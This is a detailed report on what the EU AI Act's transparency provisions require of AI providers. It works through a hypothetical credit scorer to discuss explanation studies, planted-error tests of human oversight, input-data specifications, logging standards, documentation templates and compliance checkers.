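Two recent experiments tested attributions on tabular data, the kind a credit scorer uses. The larger one, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of fraud, credit, income and medical cases. They saw the model's score and, usually, a bar chart of feature contributions with a short written summary.

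No version of the explanation made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation. But three versions clearly increased reviewers' confidence, raising the odds of a higher rating by about 50% to 60%. Reviewers were far less accurate when the model's score was wrong, with or without an explanation. Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants.

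Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, whose fraud-review software uses such explanations, so they had little reason to look for a negative result. Their experiment doesn't cover what people learn over months of use. It also reports accuracy over all cases, so it could have missed a benefit that appears only when the model is wrong.

Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 members of the public to accept or reject eight loan applications (*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*). They had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. Showing participants how much each input contributed to the AI's prediction did not improve accuracy enough to meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Participants relied more on the AI when it reported high confidence in its prediction.

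In a later analysis of the same data, Cau and Spano found that counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result, improved accuracy. Participants found them harder to understand than the displays of contributions. A new experiment is needed to confirm the finding, and people with almost no lending experience may behave differently from loan officers. The finding is still a reason for the vendor to offer the button that recalculates a score with one input changed.

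Earlier research is mixed. Cau and Spano review some studies in which explanations improved accuracy, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites others with less favorable results. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and didn't improve the joint performance of person and AI. In a study by Jesus and colleagues from the same year, people who saw attributions were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. In later experiments, users were as satisfied with explanations that carried no real information as with useful ones, so the bank can't judge an explanation by asking officers whether they like it.

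### Testing oversight with planted errors

An auditor could confirm from documents that the bank's officers have attended a course on automation bias, that the override button exists, and that the instructions describe both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of checklist audit with experiments that measure whether overseers detect and correct a system's errors.

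Checklists are inexpensive enough for small companies to complete. But they can confirm that a measure exists without showing that it works, and no list could cover every workplace. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available.

Experiments address that weakness, but they need people trained in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The company may have to repeat them when the system or the staff changes. Some aims are also hard to measure. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear.

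The case for experiments is stronger than this compromise implies, at least for errors with a known right answer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It adds that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a warning, an explanation and full power to override, an arrangement that would have passed most checklists.

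The bank could test its officers on copies of old files, so that no applicant is harmed. It would add a false missed payment to 100 files, leave the bank statements unchanged, and mix these files with 100 whose records are correct. All 200 would arrive in the officers' queue as refusals. The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors in this way and measuring how accurately and quickly people respond.

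Suppose officers overrule 70 of the 100 refusals with a false record and 10 of the 100 with correct records. On a normal day, with about 30 misread statements among 400 refusals, they would then:

- catch 21 of the 30 mistakes and miss 9;
- overrule 37 of the 370 refusals whose records were correct.

That makes 58 overrides a day. Officers who overruled 58 refusals at random would catch only about 4 of the mistakes, yet the bank's records would show the same override rate. Counting overrides, one of the checklist's indicators, therefore can't distinguish careful officers from careless ones, but testing whether they catch planted errors can.

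The bank could also test whether attributions help officers catch errors by showing attributions to only half of its officers. This would require many more files, because even if officers with attributions caught 80 of 100 planted errors and those without caught 70, the difference could still easily be chance. A small bank can't run such an experiment, but the vendor could run it before sale with officers from several customers and publish the result in its instructions. Each bank would then only need to plant occasional errors to check that its own officers do about as well.

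Article 14 does not expressly require this. An early article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should make such tests mandatory. It reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It also acknowledged successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. Until the Act's requirements apply, the bank can ask for test results in its contract with the vendor.

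A test is useful only if the bank will act on a bad result. The German research institute ZEW (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm. The EDPS similarly would keep systems that need frequent human correction out of use until their designers have dealt with the risks. If officers caught only 10 of the 30 misread statements each day, the vendor should probably fix the software that reads the statements instead of the bank giving officers another training course.

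## What instructions for input data, logs and updates must add

A loan officer can check an input against the applicant's documents only if the officer knows how the vendor defined that input, so the vendor's instructions must specify what data the bank should send. They must also explain how to read the system's logs and what each update changes. Model cards and feature attributions cover little of this.

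### Training data and input data

The AI Act defines input data as the data that a system receives, or acquires directly, and uses to produce an output. For the credit scorer, the input data are the current applicant's details, while the training data are the past loans from which the vendor built the model. The bank can learn from a description of those loans that three lenders supplied the records and that about 9% of the borrowers were under 25, but it still won't know which date to enter for an applicant who changed roles within the same company.

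In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, Article 13(3)(b)(vi), read literally, lets the vendor choose between giving specifications for the input data and describing the data sets used for training, validation and testing. Whichever the vendor chooses, Article 26(4) still requires the bank to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

If a vendor describes only its training data, the bank can compare its applicants' ages with those of the vendor's borrowers, but it can't check whether its own data fields mean the same as the vendor's.

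The choice also affects who is responsible for a mistake. Article 26(4) does not mention errors or gaps, although Article 10 requires training data to be as complete and free of errors as possible. A blank field in one application may therefore not breach Article 26(4). But Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the system's instructions. If those require a start date for every job, a bank that leaves one out is in breach. If they don't, the vendor is more likely to be responsible, because Article 15 requires its system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. The vendor therefore has a reason to write a specification, even if the word "or" makes one optional.

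### A missing start date

Suppose an applicant has missed a payment but has held the same job for nine years. The correct score is 0.15, so the bank should lend. But a clerk leaves the job's start date blank. The vendor's software replaces blank dates with today's date, calculates zero months in the job, and passes "short employment: yes" to the model. The score becomes 0.50 and the bank refuses the loan.

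An attribution would assign 0.25 to the missed payment and 0.20 to short employment. It would correctly explain the wrong score, because the model did receive both marks. The model card lists short employment as an input but does not mention the start date, because the software that converts dates is not part of the model.

To see how often this matters, suppose the start date is missing for 4% of the vendor's 10,000 test applicants, spread evenly across the four groups:

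| Applicant's true situation | Blank dates | Correct score | Score given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 240 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Still accepted |
| Missed payment only | 60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Refused instead of accepted |
| Short employment only | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |
| Both marks | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

The system gives 300 people the wrong score and refuses 60 of them, of whom 51 would have repaid.

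The bank's default figures would hardly reveal the fault. The 240 applicants with neither mark join the 2,000 who correctly score 0.10, and the default rate at that score falls from 10% to 9.5%. The 60 refused applicants get no loan, so they don't appear in those figures. The first person to notice may be an applicant with nine years in the same job who receives a letter giving short employment as a reason.

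### What a usable specification contains

The Act does not list what an input-data specification must contain. For the credit scorer's two inputs, the vendor could write:

| | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|
| Field the bank sends | Longest delay on any loan payment in the past 24 months | Start date of the job with the current employer |
| Unit or format | Whole days | Year-month-day |
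| Permitted range | 0 to 730 | From the applicant's 15th birthday to the date of application |
| How the system converts it | "Yes" if more than 30 days | "Yes" if less than 12 months before the application |
| Source | Bank statements | Payslip or employer's letter |
| Maximum age of the source | 14 days | 60 days |
| If the value is missing | No score. An officer obtains the statements. | The system calculates both possible scores. If they lead to different decisions, an officer obtains the date. |
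| If the value is out of range | No score. The screen names the field. | No score. The screen names the field. |

The rule for missing dates saves work because the date changes the decision only for applicants with a missed payment, who score 0.15 or 0.50. Applicants without one score 0.05 or 0.10, and the bank accepts both scores. Officers would need to find only 80 of the 400 missing dates.

The permitted range also catches errors that favour the applicant. Some software enters 1 January 1900 when a date is missing. Without a range check, the credit scorer would treat that as the date the applicant's job began, and could approve someone who should have scored 0.50.

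The date format matters too, because a range check doesn't catch a plausible wrong date. Suppose someone who started a job on 3 December 2027 applies for a loan in June 2028. If the bank sends "03/12/2027" and the vendor's software reads the month first, it will take the start date as 12 March and calculate 15 months in the job instead of six.

The specification should also state which people it covers. The vendor might write: "We tested the system on employees aged 18 to 70. Do not use it for self-employed applicants." Self-employed people have no employer's letter and may leave the start date blank more often than others. The table above spreads blanks evenly, but in practice they would be more common in particular groups, and most of the wrongful refusals would fall on those groups.

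Finally, the bank needs to know how to recognise drift, which occurs when its applicants no longer resemble those in the vendor's tests. In those tests, 25% of applicants had short employment. The vendor could ask the bank to investigate any month in which the share differs from that by more than 2.5 points. For a bank with 1,000 applications a month, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 15 months. The blank dates would trigger one more often than not, because they raise the expected share to 28%. A recession that forces many people into new jobs could produce the same rise, so the bank has to check individual records to find the cause.

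### Failures in systems already in use

A specification for input data has to be realistic for the place where people will use the system, as well as precise. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on nurses in 11 Thai clinics who used a Google system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. The input check worked, since it rejected poor images instead of guessing, but many clinics couldn't meet its standard, and patients faced a trip to a specialist because of a bad photograph.

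A system can also accept local data and still perform badly. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level the researchers tested, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. One possible reason for the gap between Epic's results and the hospital's is that Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. The study did not measure how much of the gap this difference explains.

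The same model later provided an example of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that when the pandemic began, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had much sicker patients than before, and many had a disease that did not exist when Epic built the model. A monthly count of alerts per patient would have revealed the change, but not whether the extra alerts were wrong.

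The largest case, Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved income measured over the wrong period. The government used the scheme to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned money while claiming. When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The scheme followed fixed rules and probably would not count as AI under the Act. But a credit-scoring system designed for monthly income could fail in the same way if it were given a yearly average, and neither a model card nor an attribution would reveal the error.

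### When the input is text

A table of fields and ranges suits a credit scorer's input data, but a system built on a language model may receive whole documents. The recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues describe, for example, takes CVs and job descriptions. It extracts information from each document, converts that information into numbers, scores how well each applicant fits the job, and produces a shortlist for a recruiter.

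Here, the software creates fields such as "years of experience" by extracting them from the CV. Suppose a CV lists employers in the left column and dates in the right. If the software matches the dates to the wrong employers, nine years in a job could become three months, even though the applicant left nothing blank and the recruiter sent the right file.

The specification therefore has to describe documents as well as values. Punzi and colleagues give developers 488 questions for checking compliance. Several cover which file formats and languages the system supports, how it translates and how the developer checked the translations. Others cover what information the software extracts and whether it puts this into a uniform template. In instructions for use, the answers might read: "Send CVs in English or Italian, as text files of up to four pages. The system can't read scanned pages, and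 we have not tested it on CVs with several columns."

One question is whether the instructions cover both the input data and the validation and testing data. This is stricter than Article 13, and it makes sense for language models. The company in the paper uses another firm's model without further training, so it has no training data to describe. The model's developer only has to give it general information about where the training data came from. If the company chose the data-set option, it could describe little more than its own test CVs.

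An instruction that a recruiter types, such as "prefer candidates with recent experience", also seems to fall within the Act's definition of input data, because the system uses it to produce the ranking. A fixed prompt that the provider wrote is better seen as part of the system. The provider should state whether recruiters may change the prompt, since its test results may not hold for other wording. Punzi and colleagues suggest keeping prompt templates as evidence, along with tests of how scores change when the developer removes particular details from a CV.

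### Logs that deployers can read

If something goes wrong with an input, the bank has to find it in the logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and letting deployers monitor it in use, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

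The Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. For the missing start date, that choice determines whether anyone can find the fault. If the log contains only what the model received, it shows "short employment: yes" and looks normal. It must also contain the blank that the bank sent. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, lists typical components of a log entry, which the vendor could fill in like this:

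| Component | Entry for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 June 2028, 10:32:05 |
| Source | Date converter, version 1.2 |
| Event code | D04 |
| Data | Start date received: blank. Date used: 14 June 2028. Short employment: yes. |
| Severity | Warning |

The bank can't act on this unless it knows what D04 means. Article 13(3)(f) covers interpreting the logs as well as collecting them, but the vendor's sample line mentions only that the bank can export them. The vendor could add: "D04 means the system replaced a missing date. Enter the date and score the application again. If D04 appears in more than 1% of a week's applications, check the connection to your loan software."

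The ISO draft also lists events that should trigger a log entry, including unusual inputs, inputs from outside the system's domain, drift and human intervention. Under the draft, the technical documentation should explain how the developer chose the relevant events, how often someone should monitor them and what happens when the log runs out of memory. If a vendor put these details only in its file for the authorities, the bank would not receive them.

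A European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the ISO text and adapts it to the Act. Under the draft, an expected change that doesn't happen counts as an event, which could cover a date that never arrives. The draft also links the required level of logging to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the logs must last until someone can identify it.

Deployers are less prominent in this draft than authorities and providers. The draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market. This explanation doesn't mention deployers, although helping them monitor the system is one of the draft's stated purposes. According to the table of contents from DIN, the clauses on events for deployers and on instructions for use are each about a page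 long at most.

Neither standard appears to be final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry. The German standards body's project page also lists the ISO text as a final draft. The enquiry on prEN 18229-1 began on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties apply to credit scorers.

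To speed up work on AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional procedure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). After a positive enquiry, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. If they use this procedure for the logging standard, a gap that banks point out during the enquiry could remain in the first edition.

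### Maintenance and planned changes

Under item (e), on maintenance, the vendor has promised quarterly updates until December 2032. The bank also needs to know whether updates install automatically, whether it can return to an earlier version, and what it has to do itself. The vendor could supply 20 invented applications with known scores, one with a blank start date, and write: "Score these after every update and any change to your own loan software. If a result differs from our list, stop and contact us." The test would take a few minutes and would have exposed the missing-date fault before the bank refused anyone.

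An update that substantially modifies a system requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the changed system, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture among changes that may affect compliance, so an update can have legal consequences even if the model stays the same.

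The vendor can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance and describing them under item (c). Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, which the recital describes as adapting automatically. A credit scorer that the vendor retrains every three months doesn't clearly fit that description. But the general definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the vendor planned in its initial assessment, so the retraining shouldn't require a new assessment either.

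This protection depends on how specific the plan is. "We will improve the model regularly" would let the vendor claim to have foreseen almost any change. A more useful entry would be: "Every three months, we retrain the model on the latest loans from the same three lenders. The inputs and their definitions stay the same. We release the new version only if it wrongly refuses no more than 3% of people who repay, and no more than 12% of those under 25." The bank could then recognise an unplanned change, such as a third input.

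### Keeping the instructions current

Unlike Article 11, on the technical documentation, Article 13 does not expressly require updates, and it sets no deadline for sending deployers a new version of the instructions. But the instructions must be correct, and an update can make them wrong overnight:

| Change | What may no longer be correct |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model on newer loans | Error rates, results by age and the meaning of each score |
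| The vendor counts a payment as missed after 60 days instead of 30 | The input-data specification, the error rates and the bank's letters to applicants |
| A supplier replaces the language model that reads bank statements | The rate of misreadings and the types of statement the system accepts |
| The bank installs new loan software | Nothing in the vendor's instructions, but the bank's fields may no longer match them |

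The supplier's change is the hardest for the vendor to control. Punzi and colleagues warn that a supplier's update, an outage or a change in a model's behaviour can make scores inconsistent. They suggest version control, a fallback for when the model fails, and monitoring for unusual outputs. The vendor's agreement with the supplier could also require notice before each update, so that the vendor can repeat its tests and revise the instructions before the bank receives the new version.

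The bank also has to keep the old instructions. Suppose it refuses an applicant in March, the vendor updates the system in April and July, and the applicant asks for an explanation in September. The current instructions might define a missed payment differently than the March instructions did. If every log entry records the model version and the bank archives the instructions for each version, it can explain the decision using the definition the system applied.

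## Templates, draft standards and checks made for the AI Act

A good template would save the vendor work and make omissions in its instructions easier to spot. Researchers have proposed at least four templates that fit the AI Act better than model cards do. They describe a whole system or its parts, unlike Explanation Cards, which accompany a single output. Most produce a record for the provider or the authorities, and none of their published evaluations tested whether people like the bank's loan officers could use the completed documents.

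### From the model to its use

*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) adapts its template from the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams that engineers use to plan software. Each card has a diagram of who interacts with the system and a table covering the context, the people involved, the normal steps, what happens when a step fails, and foreseeable misuse. The card also records the type of product, whether it is a safety component, and the area of application, all of which help determine whether a system is high-risk. None of the seven earlier methods in the paper's comparison, including model cards, recorded the type of product or whether it is a safety component.

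One sample card describes a phone app that tells blind people what is in front of them. The app can also name friends and relatives, which requires face recognition. By filling in the card, the provider would notice that face recognition could make the app high-risk under the draft Act, and could then remove that function.

For the credit scorer, the card could state that an officer takes over when the software can't read a bank statement, and that banks must not use the score to set interest rates. The card has no field for error rates.

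Six people, five of them from the European Commission, designed the card in a two-day workshop. Another 11 experts then answered a questionnaire about three examples. On average, they rated the cards 4.1 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for information about the risk level. Five of the 11 thought an important field was missing, and some confused the AI system with its use cases. Hupont and colleagues left tests with providers and users for later. They call the card a preliminary tool for assessing risk, so it would be more useful to the vendor for deciding whether it must give the bank instructions than for writing them.

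AI Cards cover more of the system. Golpayegani and colleagues designed them so that a provider can share a summary of its technical documentation without revealing sensitive details. Each card has nine sections, which include the system's components, planned changes and human involvement. The card records whether the people who use an output and the people it affects know about the AI, and how much control each group has, such as whether they can challenge, correct or reverse the output. The bank would learn from the card that its officers can reverse a refusal, but it would not learn when they should do so.

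The paper's example is an invented exam-monitoring system called Proctify. In the provider's risk assessment, students who wear glasses trigger more false alarms. The visual card summarises the risks without such details, although a second, machine-readable version can include them. An invigilator who read only the visual card might not learn to be careful with students in glasses.

The machine-readable version lets software search and update the documentation. An authority could use it, for instance, to check whether a provider has recorded any measure against discrimination.

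In a survey, 23 master's students in law and data protection, some of whom already held notable positions, gave AI Cards an average usability score of 66 out of 100. They had seen a presentation of the cards but had not used one to make a decision. Their suggestions included adding the system's limitations to the cards.

### Combining information from several suppliers

A provider that buys parts of its system has to collect information from other companies. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the supplier of a model fill in one card, the supplier of a data set another, and the provider a third for the whole project. Most entries are true, false, a number or another simple value. A program applies if-then rules to all the cards to predict whether the project complies with the Act.

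This would suit a developer comparing ten language models in an afternoon. The credit-scoring vendor could reject a model with an inadequate card before building it into the product. Marino and colleagues also argue that in many projects a model card alone is not enough to predict compliance. Their example is RegCheckAI, an apparently discontinued web tool that claimed to determine compliance from the data in a model card.

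The prediction is only as reliable as the entries. If a supplier entered "true" for accuracy testing, the vendor still wouldn't know how often the model misreads bank statements. The paper doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are or provide tools to verify what suppliers enter, and leaves both to future work. The cards are mainly for software and compliance staff, and a loan officer could do little with a list of true and false values.

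*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) also has three linked templates, for data, models and applications. The application template comes closest to instructions for use. It covers input requirements, guidance on interpreting outputs, limitations, ways to override the system, and user training. Providers keep each completed version unchanged, so a bank investigating an old refusal could find the documentation that applied at the time.

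The templates are still mainly for producing the technical file that Annex IV requires. They prompt the vendor to supply user documentation, but the vendor has to select what the bank needs and rewrite it for loan officers.

Two of the three worked examples come from software that recommends clothing sizes, which is not on the Act's high-risk list. One of the two describes a model that traces people's outlines in photographs. The model makes slightly larger errors for some body shapes, and Lucaj and colleagues conclude that developers should also test the complete system, because small errors can grow as other components process them. The third example is a high-risk system that warns supervisors of dangers on building sites.

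Thirteen company staff and two legal academics gave feedback on the templates. The staff were largely unaware of what the Act requires them to document. Seven participants worried that the templates would overwhelm people who handle only one task, and eight worried that the same information would appear in several places. The interviews tested whether the templates were usable. They didn't test whether an authority would accept a completed set, although the paper presents the templates as sufficient for certifying compliance. It also acknowledges that they probably can't cover every field in which people use AI.

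The original model card lacks five of the twelve items in Article 13. The newer templates fill these gaps to different degrees, judging by their published descriptions. Compliance Cards are not in the table because they contain values for a program to process rather than text for a deployer to read.

| Item missing from the model card | Use Case Cards | AI Cards | TechOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain outputs | No | Only whether transparency measures exist | Explanation methods, in the model template |
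| (c) Planned changes | No | Yes, with their frequency and possible effects | Partly: model updates |
| (d) Human oversight | Partly: who does what, and what happens when a step fails | Partly: who can challenge or reverse an output | Yes, although the provider has to devise the procedure |
| (e) Computing resources, lifetime and maintenance | No | No | Mostly: infrastructure and updates |
| (f) Logs | No | Only whether logging measures exist | Partly: a place for monitoring logs |

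TechOps is therefore the best starting point for the vendor, provided it treats the completed application template as raw material for the instructions.

### What a harmonised standard would settle

Even if the vendor filled in every field, it couldn't be sure an authority would consider the result sufficient. A harmonised standard would give the vendor more certainty. The European Commission requests such standards, and a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes the ones for AI.

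Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Providers may use other methods, but they must explain in the technical file how those methods meet the Act's requirements.

If the standard on transparency required error rates for each age group and a definition of every input, the vendor could check its draft against it and would no longer have to guess what "when appropriate" means for those items. The presumption of conformity would not cover anything the standard left out. For example, if the standard did not address explanations of individual outputs, the dispute about whether Article 13 requires them would continue.

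prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency. The standards bodies renumbered parts of the series in 2026, so in older papers "prEN 18229-2" means accuracy and robustness, and transparency is in Part 1. The new Part 2 still appears to be a draft, as the "pr" indicates, so following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

The final version may not include a form for providers to fill in. Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies did not include standards for documenting data, models or AI systems.

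The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 provides a transparency taxonomy, which names and defines the information about an AI system that different people may need. A vendor and a bank could use it to make sure they use terms in the same way. But it doesn't establish which items Article 13 requires, or in how much detail. It also creates no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

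Access to draft harmonised standards matters because a harmonised standard can largely decide what counts as enough. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness in standard-setting. The German standards body sells its drafts, so a consumer group that wants to know whether a standard would help people who were refused loans may have to pay before it can comment.

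### Checking that a document exists

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a catalogue first published in December 2025, lists what auditors can check until they can rely on a harmonised standard. It divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. The activities are either "controls", which examine procedures and documents, or "tests", which measure how the system behaves.

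Eight of the activities concern transparency:

| Activity | Type |
|---|---|
| The system explains its outputs through feature attributions or another recognised method | Test |
| Images highlight the regions that influenced an output | Test |
| Model cards are available and maintained | Control |
| Datasheets describing the data sets are accessible | Control |
| Users know that they are dealing with AI | Control |
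| The provider discloses limitations and assumptions | Control |
| The system communicates known risks and uncertainties | Control |
| The provider explains technical terms in plain language | Control |

None of the eight checks mentions instructions for use. The credit-scoring vendor could pass most of them by showing an auditor its SHAP display, its model card and a plain-language list of limitations, even if it never told the bank what to do about a missing start date.

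The catalogue bases its model card check on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers of those models have different duties from those in Article 13, so a card that meets the code could still be inadequate for a high-risk system.

All seven activities on human oversight are controls. An auditor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take over from the system at any time. No activity measures how many of the system's mistakes operators catch.

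The researchers applied the catalogue to a system under development with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, which detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. SHAP values help engineers check which features contributed to an alarm, and each model has documentation on its training data, assumptions and risks. This information suits the people who build the detector. When the detector raises an alarm in a truck, the driver needs to know whether to stop, and none of the entries on transparency addresses that. Some entries are recommendations, such as providing a datasheet, rather than results of a check.

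The catalogue is still useful as a first pass, and it is presented as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An auditor could add one activity for each of the twelve items in Article 13(3), which would at least show that the instructions were missing.

### Automated assessments

Manually assessing a system's compliance can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). To test how well language models could do this work, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 synthetic extracts of technical documentation. The extracts describe invented systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

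Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student judged the extracts. Three of the six rated each extract's probability of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Two annotators, one consistently strict and the other lenient, accounted for much of the disagreement, and without them alpha rose to 0.79. The widest split was over risk management in a credit scorer, which one annotator rated 1 and the other two rated 5. A vendor's chance of passing an assessment may therefore depend on who carries it out, at least until standards or court rulings leave less room for interpretation.

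Ten language models then rated the same extracts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the annotators' median rating on 113 of the 120 and matched it exactly on 60%. The weakest, o3-mini, was more generous than the annotators on 54% of the extracts. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh made its ratings less generous on average, but they then agreed less well with the annotators' overall. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

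The benchmark provides little evidence about transparency. It covers Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15, but not Article 13. The researchers also told the model that designed the breaches to avoid any that consisted only of missing details. In one extract, the provider of a system that predicts traffic hazards reports that outlying districts have about 35% of the roads but account for less than 12% of the incident records, so an assessor only has to recognise the problem. The surveys of published model cards found that developers often leave such information out, and a model that does well on this benchmark might not notice the omission.

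A small company is more likely to try a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers found 45 such tools and selected 12 for closer study, including one from the European Commission. Eight of the 12 use questionnaires. The researchers entered six fictional systems, including an online shop's chatbot and a spam filter, into all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

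The checkers' reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but many did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines the duties that apply. Their recommendations often repeated the law instead of specifying which document to write or who should write it. The checkers covered risk classification more consistently than data governance, robustness or cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues conclude that current checkers are suitable only for early orientation and may lead companies to believe they comply when they do not.

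Only one of the six cases, software that screens job applicants' CVs, was meant to be high-risk, so at most eight of the 48 reports could be expected to cover Article 13 in any detail. The researchers selected the tools in September 2025, and some may have changed since, particularly after the July 2026 amendments. Even so, advice in a report to "ensure appropriate human oversight" would not help the credit-scoring vendor decide what to write for the bank.

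### Checking that instructions work

An auditor can examine the vendor's instructions at three levels:

| Content | Does it exist? | Is it correct? | Does it work for its reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | Find the explanation | Compare the scores with actual default rates | Ask loan officers what 0.15 means and what they would do |
| Error rates by age | Find the table | Recalculate the rates from the test data | Ask the risk department what it would monitor |
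| Definition of the start date | Find the specification | Compare it with what the software does | Give clerks sample applications to enter |
| Ability to overrule a score | Find the instructions | Try the button on a test file | Plant errors and count how many officers catch |

Most of the catalogue's checks on transparency documents belong in the first column. Checks in the second column require the vendor's data or access to its system. Checks in the third must involve the people who will use the instructions, and can reveal faults that the other two kinds miss.

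For example, the vendor's specification asks for the "start date of the job with the current employer". The instructions include this phrase, and the software uses the date correctly. Suppose the vendor gives 20 clerks the instructions and the file of an applicant who joined a company nine years ago and changed roles there three months ago. Twelve enter the date the applicant joined, and eight enter the date of the new role. If the applicant has also missed a payment, the first date leads to a loan and the second to a refusal.

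The vendor could correct this by asking for the "date the applicant joined the current employer", then repeat the test with clerks who had not seen the first version. Each round would take a few minutes per clerk, far less time than answering complaints from applicants the bank refused because of a wrong date.

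## How laws in the United States and South Korea treat the same documents

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI mentioned model cards, which Article 13 of the AI Act does not. A US federal rule from the same year requires a list of facts, similar to a model card's, about predictive tools in health records. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and the federal requirement ends on 28 December 2026. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, instead requires companies to plan how they will explain results.

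These rules can be compared with Article 13 by asking whether a model card is enough, whether someone must explain individual outputs, and whether users must receive instructions on human oversight and input data.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have covered AI systems that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or a home, among other things. Like the AI Act, it separated the developer of a system from the deployer. Section 6-1-1702 listed what developers had to give deployers. The credit-scoring vendor's sample model card would have met some of the list:

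| What the developer had to supply | Does the vendor's card cover it? |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | Yes |
| A summary of the types of training data | Yes |
| Purpose, intended benefits and intended outputs | Mostly, but it states no benefits |
| Known limitations and risks of discrimination | Yes |
| How the developer evaluated the system before sale | Mostly |
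| How it checked its data sources for suitability and bias | No |
| What it did to reduce the risk of discrimination | No. The card reports that wrongful refusals fall most heavily on young women, but offers no remedy. |
| How to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it | Partly. It has nothing on monitoring. |
| Anything else deployers reasonably need to understand outputs and watch for discrimination | Partly |

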